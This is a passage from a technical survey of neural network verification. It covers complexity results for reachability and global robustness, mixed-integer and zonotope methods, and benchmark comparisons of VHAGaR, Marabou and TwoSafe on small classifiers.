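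The construction with G comes from *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), apart from the sign. Their network outputs n/2 − G(x), and they ask whether the output can reach n/2. The construction strengthens the original result because one hidden layer and one output are enough, with each input confined to the interval from 0 to 1. They also proved that reachability stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, although their networks for this result have eight layers. They extended membership in NP from ReLU to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces.

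*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) described the case of one hidden layer and one output as open, although Sälzer and Lange had already settled it for the unit cube. The paper's theorem is still stronger than theirs. Even when the input set and a threshold t are fixed in advance, deciding whether the score stays at or below t on that set is coNP-hard. This holds for every t and every input set that contains some small ball, so the difficulty does not come from an awkward choice of region.

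Their proof starts from a graph, a set of points with connecting edges, where each edge has a positive or negative whole number as its weight. It is NP-complete to decide whether the points can be split into two groups such that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per point and computes the sum of w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. For three points with weights 2, −1 and −1, this is

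2|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ − x₃| − |x₂ − x₃|.

Setting x₁ = 1 and the other inputs to 0 separates the first point from the rest, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1, the total weight of the two edges that cross the split. Multiplying all inputs by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number, so (0.001, 0, 0) still has a positive score. If the score is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. So in the worst case, checking a region around one input, however small, is as hard as checking the whole input space.

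These hard networks all have many inputs. With few inputs, a single hidden layer cannot produce many patterns. If there are two inputs, each ReLU switches along a line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. A layer of m ReLUs with d inputs produces at most about mᵈ regions, which is polynomial in m when d is fixed. But depth can make the problem hard even with few inputs, so a security classifier with a handful of features is not necessarily easy to verify. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that reachability is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each layer, if the number of layers can grow. Reachability can be decided in polynomial time for width one, and the case of width two is open.

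### Pairs of inputs

A two-input property such as monotonicity involves two runs of the network, each with its own pattern, so the number of combinations rises from 2ᵐ to 2²ᵐ. For an ACAS Xu network, 2²ᵐ is about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

The complexity class nevertheless stays the same. Together, the two runs form one network with twice as many ReLUs, so a certificate has 2m bits instead of m, and checking it still means solving one linear program. For monotonicity, this program contains the constraints for both runs, equations that make the inputs agree in all features except j, and the inequalities xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and F(x) > F(x′).

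*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) works out the complexity of several such problems. Its global robustness property is the score bound of Boetius and Leue, which requires that scores change by at most δ between inputs within distance ε of each other. Wurm reduced checking this property to checking whether two networks compute the same function. The first network runs the original network on x and on a shifted copy of x, using ReLUs to keep the shift in each feature between −ε and ε, and returns the amount by which any score difference exceeds δ. The second always returns zero. When two ReLU networks compute different functions, a short certificate can prove it, so a short certificate can also prove that a network violates global robustness.

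To prove hardness, Wurm used a network whose score lies between 0 and the number of clauses k. The score reaches k for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and never exceeds k − 1 otherwise. It is always 0 at the centre of the unit cube, so the requirement that no two inputs have scores more than k − 1/2 apart holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Wurm placed no limit on the distance between the two inputs, but a limit of ε = 1/2 also works, because every corner of the cube is that far from the centre. Deciding global robustness in this sense is coNP-complete, and so is deciding local robustness.

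Wurm also claims coNP-hardness for Lipschitz properties, but this part of the proof appears to be wrong. It assumes that the score rises steadily from the centre to the corners, but a clause with three true literals reaches its maximum a third of the way to the corner. For the unsatisfiable formula of all eight possible clauses on three variables, the score initially rises at a rate of 24 towards every corner, and the proof works only if this rate never exceeds 15. The claim may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

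Wurm points out that the argument from linear programs fails for Euclidean distance, which is not linear. It also fails for softmax confidence with three or more classes, because the condition conf(x) > τ then involves a sum of exponentials. With two classes, the condition is a bound on the margin, which is linear.

Another two-input property is injectivity, which requires that different inputs always give different outputs. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding it is coNP-complete even for a single layer of ReLUs. They also gave an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, so the exponential part depends only on the number of inputs d. They leave open whether deciding injectivity is in coNP for deeper networks. The two-run certificate seems to show that it is, because one can prove that a network is not injective by stating both patterns and one feature in which the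 inputs differ, then solving a linear program that requires the outputs to be equal.

### Smooth, quantised and repeated networks

The results so far depend on ReLU being made of straight pieces. Many networks instead use smooth functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, and for these it is unclear whether any algorithm can always decide if a network has a given property. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) links this question to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. There is an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. Tarski asked whether such an algorithm still exists when the exponential function is added, and his question is still open.

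Isac and colleagues proved that the two problems stand or fall together for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a further function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). One direction is easy, because exponentials can express all of these functions. For the other, they recovered the logarithm from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

ln(x) = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

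Logarithms turn products into sums, so a network with these functions can also express multiplication. The proof relies on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks that use sigmoid or tanh but not NLReLU, a complete verifier would still exist if the answer to Tarski's question is yes, and might exist even if the answer is no.

Allowing a small tolerance removes this difficulty and makes the problem solvable in principle, but in the worst case it is no easier than for ReLU. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that reachability up to an error ε is NP-complete for a broad range of activation functions, including the sigmoid. Bournez and colleagues showed that the problem is still this hard with only six neurons per layer. In their version, a verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and it may give either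 answer in between.

Verifying quantised networks, which store numbers with a few bits each to save memory and time, is PSPACE-hard when the property is stated as a bit-vector formula (a logical formula about strings of bits), according to Isac and colleagues. This is true even though these networks have only finitely many inputs. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, including everything in NP and coNP. For an ordinary 8-bit classifier, however, finding a violation of an easily evaluated property remains in NP, because a counterexample takes eight bits per feature and can be checked by running the network. The harder cases presumably rely on compact notation, in which a short formula can describe very long strings of bits.

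Difficulty increases more sharply when a network's output becomes its next input, as can happen in a control system. Bournez and colleagues studied ReLU networks with four inputs and four outputs, all between 0 and 1, and at most four neurons per layer. They asked whether some starting point in a given region reaches a target region within T applications of the network. If T is written as a row of T tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. If T is written in binary, the number of steps can be exponential in the length of its description, and the problem is complete for NEXP, where certificates may be exponentially long. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Without any limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case.

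The proof builds a network that imitates any given computer program. The network stores the program's memory in the digits of two numbers, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. The unused digits leave gaps that let a continuous function read the leading digit unambiguously. Most points in the region do not encode memory contents, so the fourth number permanently flags a starting point as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit. The two harder cases do not affect a classifier that processes each input once.

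### From the worst case to a particular network

If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all ReLU networks. Developers can accept that some runs will take extremely long, allow the answer "unknown", or restrict the networks that they verify. The hardness results show that limiting networks to a single hidden layer, a single output, three permitted weight values or a width of four does not by itself make the problem easy.

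The completeness results cover an unlimited family of networks and properties, so they do not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Their proofs use networks constructed to encode logical formulas or graphs. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of ACAS Xu networks despite the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. In their experiments, the search could ignore many ReLUs, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more. Bournez and colleagues caution that their worst-case analysis does not explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

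The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to the difficulty. These are the ReLUs that are on for some of the inputs in question and off for others. A verifier does not need to consider separate cases for the other ReLUs, so once it has identified the u unstable ones, it has to solve at most 2ᵘ linear programs. Sälzer and Lange similarly concluded that reachability takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. With 10 unstable neurons, a one-input property requires at most 1,024 linear programs and a two-input property at most about a million. With 30, the limits are about 10⁹ and 10¹⁸.

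These figures also show why global properties are usually harder to decide in practice than local robustness, although both belong to the same complexity class. In a small neighbourhood of one input, most ReLUs may keep the same state. Over the whole input space, many more switch, and each of these counts twice when the property involves two inputs. In the small network, the second neuron is stable for every input within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.6), because x₁ stays below x₂ there, but it is unstable on the unit square.

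## How can a verifier give an exact answer?

The usual way to check a two-input property is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network. Athavale and colleagues call this self-composition, a term from program verification, where the technique is used to check, for example, how information flows through a program.

For monotonicity in x₂, the verifier searches for two inputs of the small network, x and x′ in [0,1]², with

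x₁ = x′₁, x₂ ≤ x′₂ and f(x) > f(x′).

If a complete search finds no such pair, the property holds.

### Writing the property as a network

Some verifiers accept only a box of inputs, in which each number has its own fixed range. The constraint x₂ ≤ x′₂ does not describe a box, because the range of one number depends on the other. Boetius and Leue solve this by expressing the property itself with two auxiliary networks. An input network turns each point of a box into a pair of inputs that the property compares. A satisfaction network receives the pair and the corresponding outputs, and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the requirement is met. Nobody trains these networks. Their designers construct them by hand so that they represent the property exactly, which is possible because ReLUs can compute maxima and minima:

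max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

For monotonicity in x₂, we can use a box with three coordinates, (x₁, a, b) in [0,1]³. The input network sorts a and b and returns the pair (x₁, min(a, b)) and (x₁, max(a, b)). The satisfaction network subtracts the first score from the second. Connecting everything gives a single network,

h(x₁, a, b) = f(x₁, max(a, b)) − f(x₁, min(a, b)),

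and the small network is monotone in x₂ exactly when h is never negative on the box. At (0.2, 0.9, 0.6), for instance, the two scores are 1.1 and 0.8, so h is 0.3. An ordinary verifier can now handle the question, since it concerns one input and one output.

Boetius and Leue's monotonicity example is stricter than this because it lets the other features of the two inputs differ. Two inputs with the same x₂ could then be compared in either order, so they would have to get the same score, and the score could depend only on x₂. Giving both inputs the same x₁, as above, avoids this problem.

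Global robustness works similarly. Each point in the box consists of an input x and a shift of at most ε for each feature, and the input network returns x and the shifted input, clipped to the permitted range. If scores may change by at most c, the satisfaction network returns c minus the largest change in any score. Combining several conditions requires only maxima and minima, since "A or B" holds when the larger of the two satisfaction values is at least 0, and "A and B" holds when the smaller one is. The abstention property of Leino and colleagues can be expressed in this way. A fairness property that compares all values of a sensitive attribute uses one copy of the network for each value.

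Boetius and Leue prove that the composed network satisfies its one-input property if and only if the original network has the global property. A sound and complete verifier for one-input properties is therefore also sound and complete for global ones, provided it can process networks whose connections branch and rejoin. Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a verifier that already could, but report no experiments. The construction lets such a verifier check global properties but does not shorten its search, and they do not expect it to make specialised methods unnecessary.

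### A ReLU as four inequalities

One way to carry out that search is mixed-integer programming. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use an encoding that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake published in 2019 for local robustness. Suppose a ReLU has input s and output z, and s is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is on, and four inequalities connect the variables:

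z ≥ 0

z ≥ s

z ≤ u·a

z ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ s, which together with z ≥ s gives z = s. Since z cannot be negative, neither can s. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0 and s ≤ 0. The last inequality then becomes z ≤ s − l, which always holds. The inequalities allow exactly the pairs (s, z) that the ReLU can produce. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

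In the small network, the first neuron is always on, and the input of the second, x₁ − x₂, lies between −1 and 1. Finding the highest score therefore means solving

maximise x₁ + x₂ + z

subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, z ≥ 0, z ≥ x₁ − x₂, z ≤ a, z ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a, and a is 0 or 1.

When a = 1, z equals x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₁, which is at most 2. When a = 0, z is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The input (1, 1) has a score of 2, so the exact maximum is 2.

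A solver can normally find the maximum without trying every combination of binary values. It usually begins by letting a be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Adding the two upper limits on z gives 2z ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1, so the score is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, or 2.5 at (1, 1). Running the network on (1, 1) gives 2, so the maximum is between 2 and 2.5. Solving again with a fixed at 0 and then at 1 shows that the maximum is exactly 2. In a larger network, the solver can skip many combinations because their upper bound is already below a score found elsewhere.

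Any correct limits l and u lead to the same final answer, but they affect how long the verifier takes to reach it. With limits of −10 and 10 instead of −1 and 1, the initial upper bound in this example would be 7. Verifiers therefore solve smaller optimisation problems to tighten the limits before starting the main search.

Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, and its successor Marabou search differently. They adapt the simplex algorithm, which solves linear programs by adjusting a trial solution step by step. They treat the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and initially ignore the link between them. To check whether the small network can score 2.5, such a solver might try the input (1, 1) with s = 0 and z = 0.5, which satisfies every linear condition but breaks the link between s and z. It then changes s or z to agree with the other and adjusts the remaining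 variables, which may break the link at another neuron. The solver considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only if the same ReLU keeps needing repair. Here both cases are impossible, so the answer is no. The advantage of this method is that the solver may never have to split many of the ReLUs.

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues extended Marabou to handle two copies of a network and used binary search to find the lowest confidence threshold at which a network is robust or fair. Marabou cannot handle softmax exactly, so they used a linear approximation, which keeps the proofs sound but may make the threshold higher than necessary. According to their 2026 paper, the method handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs.

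### VHAGaR

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built VHAGaR to calculate the smallest sufficient margin for a given perturbation. A sufficient margin must work for all inputs, but a mixed-integer solver looks for a single solution. VHAGaR therefore computes the largest margin at which the perturbation can still flip some input's classification. The two margins differ only by the smallest difference the computer can represent.

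For the positive class of the small network and ε = 0.1, the program is

maximise f(x) − 1

subject to f(x′) ≤ 1 and |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ 0.1 for both features,

where f(x′) ≤ 1 replaces the strict inequality f(x′) < 1, which solvers cannot handle. Each copy has one unstable neuron, so there are four combinations of binary values. The maximum is 0.2 in each of them, for example with x = (0.6, 0.6) and x′ = (0.5, 0.5), which confirms the margin calculated earlier. With more than two classes, VHAGaR solves a separate program for each class that the perturbed input might be assigned to, and takes the largest result.

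Two copies of a network with thousands of neurons have thousands of binary variables, so VHAGaR first looks for dependencies between the copies. Suppose the only permitted perturbation darkens the small network's input, lowering both features by the same amount. Then x₁ − x₂ stays the same, so the second neuron has the same output in both copies. Its two binary variables must be equal, and only two combinations remain. If the perturbation blackens one pixel of an image, every neuron in the first layer that does not receive this pixel has the same value in both copies.

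VHAGaR passes such relations from layer to layer. If every weighted input of a neuron is at least as large in one copy as in the other, its output is also at least as large in that copy. When this rule does not determine the relation, VHAGaR may use the solver to find the largest and smallest possible difference between the neuron's two values, stopping as soon as the sign of the difference is clear. These relations all hold in the network, so adding them to the program shortens the search without changing the result.

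At the same time, VHAGaR looks for counterexamples with a hyper-adversarial attack. An ordinary adversarial attack searches for a perturbation that changes the class of a given input. VHAGaR isn't given an input, so its attack adjusts the inputs as well as the perturbations. It selects up to 10,000 starting inputs with widely varying margins from a data set and random noise. It then follows the network's gradients to try to raise each input's margin while pushing the perturbed version into another class. Every success is a real counterexample, and its margin is a lower bound on the answer, so the solver can ignore everything below it. The attack also provides hints about the binary variables. If a ReLU is on in more than 95% of the successful inputs, the solver starts its search with that ReLU on.

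During the search, the solver keeps a lower bound, the largest margin at which it has found a counterexample, and an upper bound, the largest margin it has not yet ruled out. The bounds meet given enough time, and a user who stops the program earlier still gets a correct interval. In one example, with a 540-neuron network and a perturbation that blackens part of the image, the bounds met within 72 seconds. With the encoding alone, the gap was still large after ten minutes.

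In a separate comparison on two MNIST networks, VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster than a version with neither dependencies nor attack, but only 1.7 times faster than a version with dependencies alone, so most of the improvement came from the dependencies. When the perturbation blackened a square of 3 × 3 pixels, the plain encoding had only narrowed the answer to between 4% and 24% after three hours, while VHAGaR returned a single value, 9%, in about a minute. Percentages here and in the table below are relative to the highest margin that any input can reach for the class.

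### Results against Marabou and sampling

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). The main MNIST networks had 20, 100, 550 and 2,077 neurons, the Fashion-MNIST network had 550 and the CIFAR-10 network had 664. The perturbations included small changes to every pixel, changes in brightness or contrast, blackened squares, altered patches, shifts and rotations. The solver had up to three hours for each pair of original and target class.

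Marabou can only determine whether a network is robust at a given margin, so it was combined with binary search. Two sampling methods were also tried, each with 70,000 inputs. Dataset sampling estimates the largest margin at which each input's classification can be flipped, for inputs in a data set, and returns the maximum. Random sampling draws inputs from a Gaussian distribution and returns the average.

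The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 6.5 times as high as Marabou's, 9.2 times as high as those from dataset sampling and 25.6 times as high as those from random sampling. The sampling methods were more than 100 times faster than VHAGaR, but they give no upper bound, so they cannot prove robustness. The table shows some of the results, averaged over class pairs.

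| Classifier (neurons) | Perturbation | VHAGaR's bounds | VHAGaR's time | Marabou's bounds | Dataset sampling | Highest margin in data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (100) | each pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 min | 54–154% | 42% | 73% |
| MNIST (550) | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 min | 3–181% | 12% | 30% |
| MNIST (2,077) | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25–25% | 4.9 min | 0–304% | 12% | 42% |
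| MNIST (550) | shift by 1 to 3 pixels in each direction | 93–93% | 3.8 min | 5–212% | 19% | 30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (550) | brighter by up to 0.1 | 17–52% | 118 min | 14–130% | 2% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 (664) | black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 15–18% | 26 min | 0–300% | 3% | 43% |

The gap of 154.7 makes Marabou look worse than it is. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not state the unit of the average gaps, but every upper bound they list for Marabou is above 100%. No input can have a margin above 100%, so these bounds rule nothing out. Replacing them with 100% would reduce the gap considerably. In the first row of the table, it would fall from 100 percentage points to 46, which is still much larger than VHAGaR's gap of 1.

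The published figures are also inconsistent. In three rows for the MNIST network with 550 neurons, Marabou's lower bound is higher than VHAGaR's upper bound. For a 3 × 3 patch in the centre of the image, for example, Marabou's lower bound is 24% and VHAGaR's upper bound is 13%. These bounds cannot both be correct if they describe the same class pairs. Either the averages cover different pairs or one of the tools made numerical errors. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

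The comparison with random sampling is also uneven, because an average over inputs will normally be lower than the maximum that VHAGaR looks for. Dataset sampling is a fairer comparison, but it can miss vulnerable inputs. When the perturbation blackened a 5 × 5 square in the corner of MNIST images, dataset sampling returned 0% for the network with 550 neurons, while VHAGaR found that the perturbation could flip the classification of inputs with margins of up to 9%.

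Network size was a poor predictor of difficulty. For small pixel changes, VHAGaR found the exact answer in under five minutes on the network with 2,077 neurons, but did not find it within three hours on the network with 550.

### What a remaining gap means

Any margin above VHAGaR's upper bound is proven safe, and the property fails at any margin up to the lower bound. Between the two, the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample. For the Fashion-MNIST network, the smallest sufficient margin for brightening may be from 17% to 52%. A developer who needs a guarantee has to use 52%, but the highest margin of any image in the data set is 46%, so on these average figures the guarantee covers none of the images. If further computation lowered the upper bound to 17%, the guarantee might cover many of them.

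Closing the gap between the bounds gives an exact answer, but not always a useful guarantee. For shifts of the MNIST images, the bounds agree at 93%, but no margin in the data set exceeds 30%, so the network has no useful global guarantee against shifts. Noise images may be the cause.

Bounds for particular target classes can be more informative. When the perturbation blackened a 5 × 5 square in the middle of the image, the MNIST network with 550 neurons could not mistake a "5" for a "4" if its margin was above 2 (in units of the score). Ruling out a "0" required a margin above 13. A developer can use such differences to see which confusions need attention.

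### Exact methods since 2025

Recent work continues to develop mixed-integer programming for local robustness. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* describes BaVerLy, a verifier that encodes a batch of neighbourhoods in one program and uses another program to check those it flags as possibly non-robust. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) examines when a solver could save time by reusing information from an earlier, similar problem.

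For two-input properties, two tools from 2026 give up exactness to save time. Athavale and colleagues use a relaxation. Fukuda and colleagues split the problem into cases, as an exact solver does, but they split on which copy has the higher input to a neuron, which does not determine whether either ReLU is on. If the input to the small network's second neuron is 0.1 higher in one copy, the neuron's output in that copy may be higher by anything from 0 to 0.1. Some uncertainty can therefore remain after all the splits, and Fukuda and colleagues describe their method as incomplete.

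## How do approximate verifiers handle larger networks?

An approximate verifier uses a relaxation to bound the output in one pass through the network, without searching through on/off patterns. The simplest relaxation is a separate interval for each neuron, but separate intervals don't record how the neurons' values depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example that resembles the small network without its ReLUs. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ lies between −2 and 2. But x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have the range [−2, 2], so adding their intervals gives [−4, 4].

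### One pass with zonotopes

A zonotope keeps these links by writing every neuron as a linear expression in shared variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. The unit square becomes

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.

Each variable, with its coefficients, is called a generator. Weighted sums cause no error. In the small network, the inputs of the two neurons are

x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂,

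x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂.

The range of such an expression is its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients, here [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The first neuron is stable, so its expression passes through unchanged. The second is unstable, and no linear expression can follow the bend in its ReLU. The verifier therefore encloses the bend in a slanted band and adds a new variable, e₃, for the position within the band. Athavale and colleagues use 0.5 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃ for the second neuron's output in their 2026 paper. Adding the first neuron gives

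f(x) = 1.5 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.5e₃,

which ranges from 0 to 3. The true range is [0, 2], so the claim f(x) ≤ 2.5 is true but remains unproved.

The band in this example is twice as high as it needs to be. If s is the neuron's input, the band runs from 0.5s to 0.5s + 1, but ReLU(s) never exceeds 0.5s + 0.5 for s between −1 and 1. Halving its height gives an output range of [0, 2.5], which proves f(x) ≤ 2.5 but not, for instance, f(x) ≤ 2.2.

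Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. In the small network, treating the second neuron's on and off states separately gives the exact maximum of 2, which proves both claims. In a larger network, the verifier bounds each case and splits it again if the bound is too loose. It stops when it has settled every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

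Bounds can loosen quickly with depth, because each layer's error enters the next layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this with CROWN, which works backwards from the output to bound it by linear functions of the inputs. To spread a network over two graphics processors, they replaced CROWN's bounds for some hidden neurons with plain intervals. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a digit classifier of depth 4 (labelled 256×4) and by up to 792 in a classifier of depth 6 (256×6).

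### Why differences need their own bounds

For a two-input property, a verifier could bound each copy of the network separately and subtract the results. Suppose the two inputs of the small network differ by at most 0.1 in each feature. Subtracting one copy's range of [0, 3] from the other's gives a score difference of up to 3 in either direction. Tighter relaxations hardly help, because the separate ranges contain no information about the distance between the inputs. Even the exact ranges, [0, 2] for each copy, give ±2, but a difference of 2 would require one input with x₁ = 1 and the other at (0, 0), which differ by far more than 0.1.

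A verifier can instead propagate the difference itself. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two inputs in x₁ and x₂. The inputs of the two neurons then differ by d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, both between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU never reverses a difference and never enlarges it, so

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s′) lies between 0 and s − s′.

Each neuron's output therefore differs by at most 0.2, and the score differs by at most 0.4. Keeping a linear expression for the difference gives a tighter bound. The second neuron's output difference lies within 0.1 of 0.5(d₁ − d₂), so the score difference lies within 0.1 of 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂.

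| Method | Bound on the score difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the zonotope ranges | ±3 |
| Subtracting the exact ranges | ±2 |
| Tracking the difference with intervals | ±0.4 |
| Tracking the difference with linear expressions | ±0.3 |
| True value | ±0.2 |

Researchers first used this technique to compare two networks on the same input, such as a network and a compressed version of it. VeryDiff, a tool that Teuber and colleagues published in 2025, does this with zonotopes. Global robustness instead requires comparing a single network's behavior on different inputs.

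### From Marabou to TwoSafe

The first method for confidence-based global robustness, the 2024 extension of Marabou by Athavale and colleagues, did not track differences. To approximate softmax, they estimated the confidence from the lead over the strongest rival class and replaced the resulting curve with 35 straight segments. For n classes, their estimate can fall short of the true confidence by up to

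(√(n − 1) − 1) / (√(n − 1) + 1) + 0.01.

The estimated confidence can be off by up to 1 percentage point for two classes, 34 for five and 51 for ten. To cover every input with a confidence above 90% in a five-class network, Marabou therefore has to prove the property for all inputs with an estimate above 56%. These include inputs whose true confidence is well below 90%, which can lead to spurious counterexamples.

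The 2024 experiments used four networks for tabular data, with up to 50 neurons according to the paper. For a credit-risk network, Marabou found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 70% and proofs above 75%, even for large input distances. For networks that predict incomes and bar-exam results, the paper reports proofs for confidence above 50%. With two classes, every input off the decision boundary has confidence above 50%. Taken literally, the result would therefore suggest that the classifiers are uninformative, since the chain argument would imply that changes in continuous features never change the class.

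TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues introduced in June 2026, extends VeryDiff to pairs of different inputs. The difficulty is to describe all pairs within a distance of 0.1 without losing the link between them. TwoSafe writes each feature of the two inputs as

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q,

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q′.

The shared variable p moves both inputs together, while q and q′ move them separately. Each input can reach every value from 0 to 1, and their difference, 0.05(q − q′), is at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that this encoding contains exactly the permitted pairs.

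More obvious encodings of the two inputs fail. If both inputs use the same variables, they are always equal and the verifier misses violations. If they use entirely separate variables, their difference initially ranges from −1 to 1, which makes the bounds very loose. If the second input is written as the first plus a shift of up to 0.1, the second input can range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report violations outside the input space.

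TwoSafe propagates three zonotopes, one for each copy and one for the difference. It then solves linear programs to check whether the resulting outputs could violate the property. For each pair of different classes j and k, the program asks for values of the shared variables such that

- in the first copy, class j leads every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ))
- in the second copy, class k leads every other class by the same amount, or by at least 0 for the asymmetric property
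- the difference between the two copies' outputs agrees with the difference zonotope.

If no pair of classes has a solution, the property holds. With five classes, there are up to 20 such programs.

In the small network, the symmetric property with a margin of m fails only if one score is at least 1 + m and the other is at most 1 − m, which puts them at least 2m apart. A bound of 0.3 on the difference therefore rules out a violation for every m above 0.15, which corresponds to a confidence of 53.7%. The true threshold is 52.5%. Without a bound on the difference, the separate ranges rule out a violation only for m above 1, a margin that no input has.

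### Splitting without losing pairs

When a program has a solution, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding pair of inputs. If the pair is a real violation, the search ends. Otherwise, TwoSafe splits the problem.

Dividing the input space and checking each part separately is sound for one-input properties but not for two-input ones. Suppose a verifier splits the small network's input space at x₁ = 0.5 and requires both inputs to lie in the same half. It never compares (0.45, 0) with (0.55, 0), which score 0.9 and 1.1 and belong to different classes. The decision boundary meets the edge x₂ = 0 exactly at the split, so the verifier would miss every change of class along that edge.

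TwoSafe splits the range of a generator's variable instead. Both inputs have an x₁ between 0 and 0.55 when p is between −1 and 0, and between 0.45 and 1 when p is between 0 and 1. The missing pair lies in the overlap. TwoSafe can also split q or q′, and it chooses the variable with the largest estimated influence on the output.

### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks: the bar-exam network ("Law"), ACAS Xu, the activity-recognition network ("HAR") and a particle classifier designed for CERN's Large Hadron Collider ("LHC"). Each problem had a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. Percentages in the table are confidence thresholds.

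| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | Change per input | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | proved at 60% (1.5 s) | proved at 60% (2 s) |
| LHC | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | proved at 90% (0.7 s) and 99% (2.4 s); timeout at 60–80% | proved at 80% (58 s), 90% (38 s) and 99% (5 s); timeout at 60% and 70% |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | proved at 70% (6,742 s) and 99% (182 s); timeout at 60% | proved at 60% (6,914 s), 70% (6,355 s) and 99% (146 s) |
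| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | proved at 60–99% (at most 2.4 s) | proved at 60–99% (at most 12.4 s) |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | proved at 99% (2.5 s); timeout at 80% and 90%; out of memory at 60% and 70% | proved at 90% (11 s) and 99% (7 s); timeout at 70% and 80%; violated at 60% |

The 2024 method solved only the Law problems. It either timed out or returned spurious counterexamples on LHC and ACAS Xu, and it always ran out of memory on HAR. According to the 2026 paper, the method had previously handled at most 15 ReLUs.

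The table leaves the asymmetric property for HAR at 60% unsettled because TwoSafe ran out of memory before finding a violation. However, the counterexample to the symmetric property for HAR at 60% shows that the asymmetric property is also false, since any pair that violates the symmetric property violates the asymmetric one.

The largest network, the one for HAR, was also among the easiest to verify. None of TwoSafe's proofs for it needed a split, even though the input box covers the full range of every sensor. The network was trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which Athavale and colleagues note has helped with other verification problems. A change of 0.001 is also only 1/2,000 of a sensor's range. ACAS Xu has fewer ReLUs, but they are in six successive layers. Proving its symmetric property took 2,838 splits at 99% and 168,798 at 60%.

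The ACAS Xu result covers much less of the input space, since Athavale and colleagues confined three of the five inputs to narrow intervals. The guarantee may also apply to no inputs at all, because TwoSafe found none with confidence above the threshold.

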